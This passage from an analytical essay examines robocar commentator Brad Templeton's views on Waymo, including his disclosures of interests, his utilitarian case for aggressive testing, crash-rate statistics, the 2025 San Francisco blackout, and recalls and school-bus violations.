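In 2016, Templeton came closest to criticising Google's strategy when discussing its speed. Google waited until 2015 to give someone from outside the company, a blind man named Steve Mahan, a ride on public streets in a car with no steering wheel or safety driver. Templeton thought it had taken six years partly because Google was a big company. Otto, a truck start-up that Uber bought in 2016, had filmed a truck on a Nevada highway with nobody behind the wheel within months of its founding. Uber had skirted and even broken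 the law until it got the law changed, which a large corporation couldn't do. He expected Waymo to have more freedom as a separate company.

In 2022 Templeton wrote that Uber had broken regulations that "needed to be broken", but he also asked how to keep that start from leading to a more serious lack of ethics. Don Burnette, who left Google's team to help found Otto, blamed Google's culture rather than caution. He told the podcast Search Engine that the culture didn't force people to make hard decisions or focus on a market.

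Templeton probably left Google before the events on which his comparison with Otto and Uber depends, so he formed at least that part of the judgement later. Surprisingly, his 2016 article doesn't mention his old argument that people die in each year of waiting. Writing about Tesla in 2025, he presented Waymo's decade with safety drivers as a long example of normal practice.

When John Krafcik, a car-industry veteran, stepped down as Waymo's chief executive in April 2021, Dolgov and Tekedra Mawakana replaced him. In *Waymo CEO Krafcik Steps Down; New Co-CEOs Come From Tech, Not Auto* (2021), which introduced his Forbes column on the change, Templeton found it most interesting that neither had a background in the car industry. That isn't quite right for Dolgov, who had once been a researcher at Toyota, according to The National. Mawakana had come from AOL, Yahoo and eBay. The National also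 described the change as a move from cars to technology. According to a reader who quoted from the column, Templeton wrote that Google doesn't ask "how high?" when others tell it to jump.

Templeton could claim the most inside knowledge about Dolgov, whom he had worked with on the original team. Krafcik had joined about five and a half years earlier, according to Waymo (2021), which means late 2015. Templeton had probably left by then, so he would have known most of Krafcik's tenure only as an outsider.

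### How he discloses his interests

Templeton opened that 2021 post by mentioning that he had worked at Waymo, a looser description than the "consultant" in his 2011 announcement. The reader who quoted the column accused him of absorbing Google's sense of entitlement and objected that he had declined to write about Anthony Levandowski's rift with the team and departure. Templeton's confidentiality agreement or loyalty to former colleagues might explain why he declined.

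His disclosures in other posts are uneven. In the 2017 post on maps, he says that TomTom, a navigation company, entered the field with his encouragement, but he calls Google the "biggest and first player" without mentioning that he had worked for it. When a reader accused him of advertising Here, another map company, he answered that he would hardly have started by mocking its name. *Cameras or Lasers?* reports the low prices of Quanergy, a lidar maker, and discloses in the same sentence that he advises the company. That interest bears directly on his argument that lidar would become cheap. His March 2017 post makes much the same case and links to the article, but doesn't mention Quanergy or his work for Google.

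By 2025 he also had links to Tesla. *Robotaxi Rivals*, a retelling of one of his Forbes columns by the Tesla accessory seller EVANNEX, reports that he owned a Tesla with FSD and had once spent an hour trying to persuade Musk to pursue robotaxis. It quotes him as saying, "I do know all sides fairly well." The Driverless Digest's *Lessons from the Great Waymo Outage of 2025* (2026) introduced him as someone who had advised the robotaxi companies Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, and the delivery-robot company Starship. Having advised Waymo's rivals makes him less likely to favour Waymo over them, but it doesn't make him less likely to favour robotaxi companies over Tesla.

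## What he has said about Waymo's safety

Templeton set out his views on robocar safety most fully in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog essay from about 2018. An Uber test car had recently killed a pedestrian, and some people were arguing that even testing with safety drivers was reckless. In response, he expanded the argument about delay that he had been making since before he worked for Google.

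### What counts as safe enough

Templeton assumed that robocars get safer mainly by driving on public roads, because engineers fix the mistakes that turn up there. He also assumed that a fleet grows exponentially after launch until it levels off, so launching a year late delays that point by about a year.

He gave the extreme example of a prototype that kills one person every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. It would kill 100 people in 100 million miles of testing. If the finished car killed one person every 500 million miles and replaced human drivers for a trillion miles a year, it would kill 2,000 people a year, compared with 12,500 killed by human drivers over the same distance. Each year of delay would therefore lead to 10,500 more deaths, about 100 times as many as the testing caused. He expected real developers to do far better than this prototype. Waymo had by then driven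 10 million miles and caused one minor crash.

By this calculation, a risk is worth taking only if it brings the finished car sooner. Templeton accepted that a shocking death could cause a backlash that slows every company down, and that the early deaths would bring no benefit if robocars never became safer than people. So he recommended "aggressive development with reasonable prudence". He thought companies should take risks that speed up the work, spend money on safety drivers where that reduces risk without causing delay, and take special care around pedestrians and other outsiders. By this standard he judged Uber too careless and Waymo "probably" not aggressive enough, a criticism he had not made in his 2016 article on Waymo.

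His benchmark is the average human driver. He described a car that launches once it beats that average and later becomes perhaps eight times safer. He said that launching a car somewhat worse than the average would be less outrageous than it sounds, since society lets teenagers drive badly so that they can become safer adults. This standard is much lower than the one he suggested in 2010, a billion miles between deaths. He doesn't connect the change with Google, and it follows fairly naturally from his older argument about delay.

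Templeton thought courts should make companies compensate the people they hurt in individual incidents, but that public policy should deal with overall risk. He suggested asking whether it is moral to raise the risk on the roads very slightly for a short time to cut it massively later. That is a fair description of what a company does when it tests a car. But rephrasing the question doesn't change the expected number of deaths, and the people exposed to the extra risk still haven't agreed to it.

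### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars on its Safety Impact page, next to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
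| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The rate is the number of Waymo cars in crashes of a given kind, regardless of fault, divided by the miles driven. For injuries, Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles amounts to about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate. The human benchmark also counts vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars, and the total includes both cars' miles.

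Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police reports and adjusts them. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury benchmark because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If Waymo makes the second adjustment by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74 per cent. The benchmark is also limited because it doesn't adjust for the time of day, includes drunk and tired drivers, and leaves out freeways.

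Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city. The crash rate was 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which minor crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the 68 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. But their injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

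Templeton called Waymo "pretty good" in a Forbes column of 23 January 2026, quoted in a forum post titled *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*. He wrote that people have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles and a minor one about every 150,000, so 200 perfect drives in a row might mean that a car is only 1 per cent of the way there. His figure is right if a drive is seven or eight miles long, since 200 drives then come to about 1,500 miles, or 1 per cent of 150,000. He was criticising Tesla, which he thought should publish its data if the data were so good. His praise of Waymo came before the June 2026 figures.

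In his 2018 essay he had also rejected a RAND study that, as he described it, required billions of miles to prove a robocar safe. Waymo's figures partly support his view, because they include enough injury crashes to show a large difference from human drivers. Deaths are much harder to compare, because at one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have killed only about three people over the same distance.

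Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor, is less impressed, and called Waymo's claims overstated in a reply to a newsletter reader. He wrote that it would take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. He expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time until then, because society will demand it. David Zipper also thinks the question is open, and argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

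The IIHS study makes it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. Koopman has a stronger case that the average driver is the wrong comparison. *Better Than Whom?*, a newsletter essay that discusses his view, describes a Waymo car that braked for a child faster than a typical person could have. A careful professional might already have been driving more slowly. The essay points out that society holds bus and taxi drivers to this higher standard, and robotaxis carry paying passengers too.

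Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. Another newsletter essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, counts blocking a fire truck or passing a stopped school bus as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Waymo has had trouble with emergency vehicles and school buses.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* Waymo suspended its service,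 told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that service resumed the next day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere checks that its plan is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some blocked traffic while they waited.

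Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes a person one minute. About 17 people could keep up. If a blackout makes every car send six questions an hour, the company needs 100 people, so a staff that is more than large enough on a normal day can be far too small when every car has the same problem.

Waymo said it had set up these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its main fix was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

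Templeton discussed the outage in January 2026 on the KQED public radio programme *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* (2026). He was surprised because he knew Waymo had teams who imagine the worst that could happen and simulate it. He thought the company failed to foresee how many requests would arrive at once and "ran out of people" to answer them.

He also suggested a reason for the surge that Waymo had not given. He said human drivers don't know the rules for dead traffic lights well and, after a while, began driving through unpredictably. The cars detected this and requested help. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and he presented it as something he had pieced together. If he is right, alerting the cars to a power cut will solve only part of the problem, because they also have to cope with drivers who don't follow the rules.

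Templeton drew on his time at Google once, recalling that one of the team's first realisations was that a car can't just drive timidly and has to assert itself at a four-way stop. This helps to explain why Waymo's cars could cross thousands of dark signals, but it isn't evidence of how Waymo staffed remote assistance in 2025, more than a decade after he had probably left. He didn't mention his patents on traffic signals.

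He was forgiving about the outage as a whole. As far as he could tell, nobody had been in real danger, and he thought it was worth some traffic congestion to learn the lesson before a major earthquake. He said people should judge robocars by how they adapt to their mistakes. The presenter, Alexis Madrigal, replied that "maybe we judge them on both things".

Another guest, Jeffrey Tumlin, who had run San Francisco's transport agency, was not surprised. He said the city had been asking robotaxi companies for six years what their cars would do in an earthquake, when the mobile network might also fail and fire crews would need clear roads. The companies had always answered that the cars would stop and wait for rescue. He blamed a definition of safety that covers only avoiding collisions, since a car that stops wherever it is does very well by that definition. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi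 risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December outage did knock out mobile networks.

Tumlin has the stronger argument. The city had warned the companies, and a similar failure was already public. In July 2022 Templeton himself wrote about Cruise robotaxis that were freezing in groups and sometimes blocking intersections, which he thought was "not that big a deal". The cause was different, a fault in the cars' communication with a server, but in both cases many cars failed together because they depended on the same remote system. Templeton's 2014 estimate of how often a car would get stuck at a construction zone also overlooked this risk, since he multiplied the chances of separate failures as if they never had a common cause. His tolerance for Cruise does suggest that he wasn't making a special excuse for his old client.

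Waymo's list of fixes doesn't include more remote staff or specify what a car should do when it can't reach them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith regards the car's behaviour while it waits for help as the crucial question. He argues that a car counts as fully driverless under the industry's usual definitions only if it can keep moving safely or reach a suitably safe stop without that help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away. That car failed on its own, without a blackout overloading the remote staff.

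### Recalls and repeated mistakes

Templeton also objects to recalls because he thinks robocars should be judged by how they adapt. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped partway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn into its path. The Prius, going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, went straight and hit it, causing minor injuries. Cruise changed its software within three days. It later filed a recall notice and, according to teiss, said the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had suggested doing so.

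In *Cruise ‘Recalls’ Robotaxis After Crash, But The Recall Is The Wrong Mechanism* (2022), Templeton argued that a recall was the wrong procedure because no car had to go back to a garage, and Cruise had never sold the cars, so it had no customers to recall them from. He also argued that almost every software update fixes some safety problem, and companies can't go through a slow official process for each one. He agreed that companies should report crashes and fixes, and wanted NHTSA to streamline the system.

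He called the crash itself "not a great omen", since Cruise had driven at most 300,000 miles without a safety driver and people have an injury crash about once every million miles. His assessment is about right, because a car exactly as safe as a person would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one such crash in its first 250,000 miles.

Companies kept using recalls. Cruise filed another in November 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and said it would probably file more to inform NHTSA and the public about updates, as Fortune (2023) reported. Such a recall is mainly a public notice, close to the reporting Templeton wanted but with a different name.

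Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 fits his objection well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and had already updated them. Templeton doesn't appear to have commented on this recall.

Later events cast doubt on his claim on KQED that "robots don't make the same mistake twice". Waymo had said it believed the update was sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, but Austin's schools had already reported five more incidents since the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued after the recall, and the district had documented 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reported. The NTSB, the federal agency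 that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents from 12 and 14 January and has not yet determined a cause.

Templeton had immediately qualified the claim, saying that programmers fix a mistake once they have learned the lesson, and the later incidents may have had a different cause. But a school district needs to know whether the cars still pass its buses, whatever the cause. The recall helped because it made Waymo's description of the fault and the fix public, so others could compare it with what the cars did next.

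On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department acted because cars had kept entering active construction zones despite corrective action in May, and one had tried to get around a police traffic break. Waymo has since paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and says it is working with officials to resume them (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).
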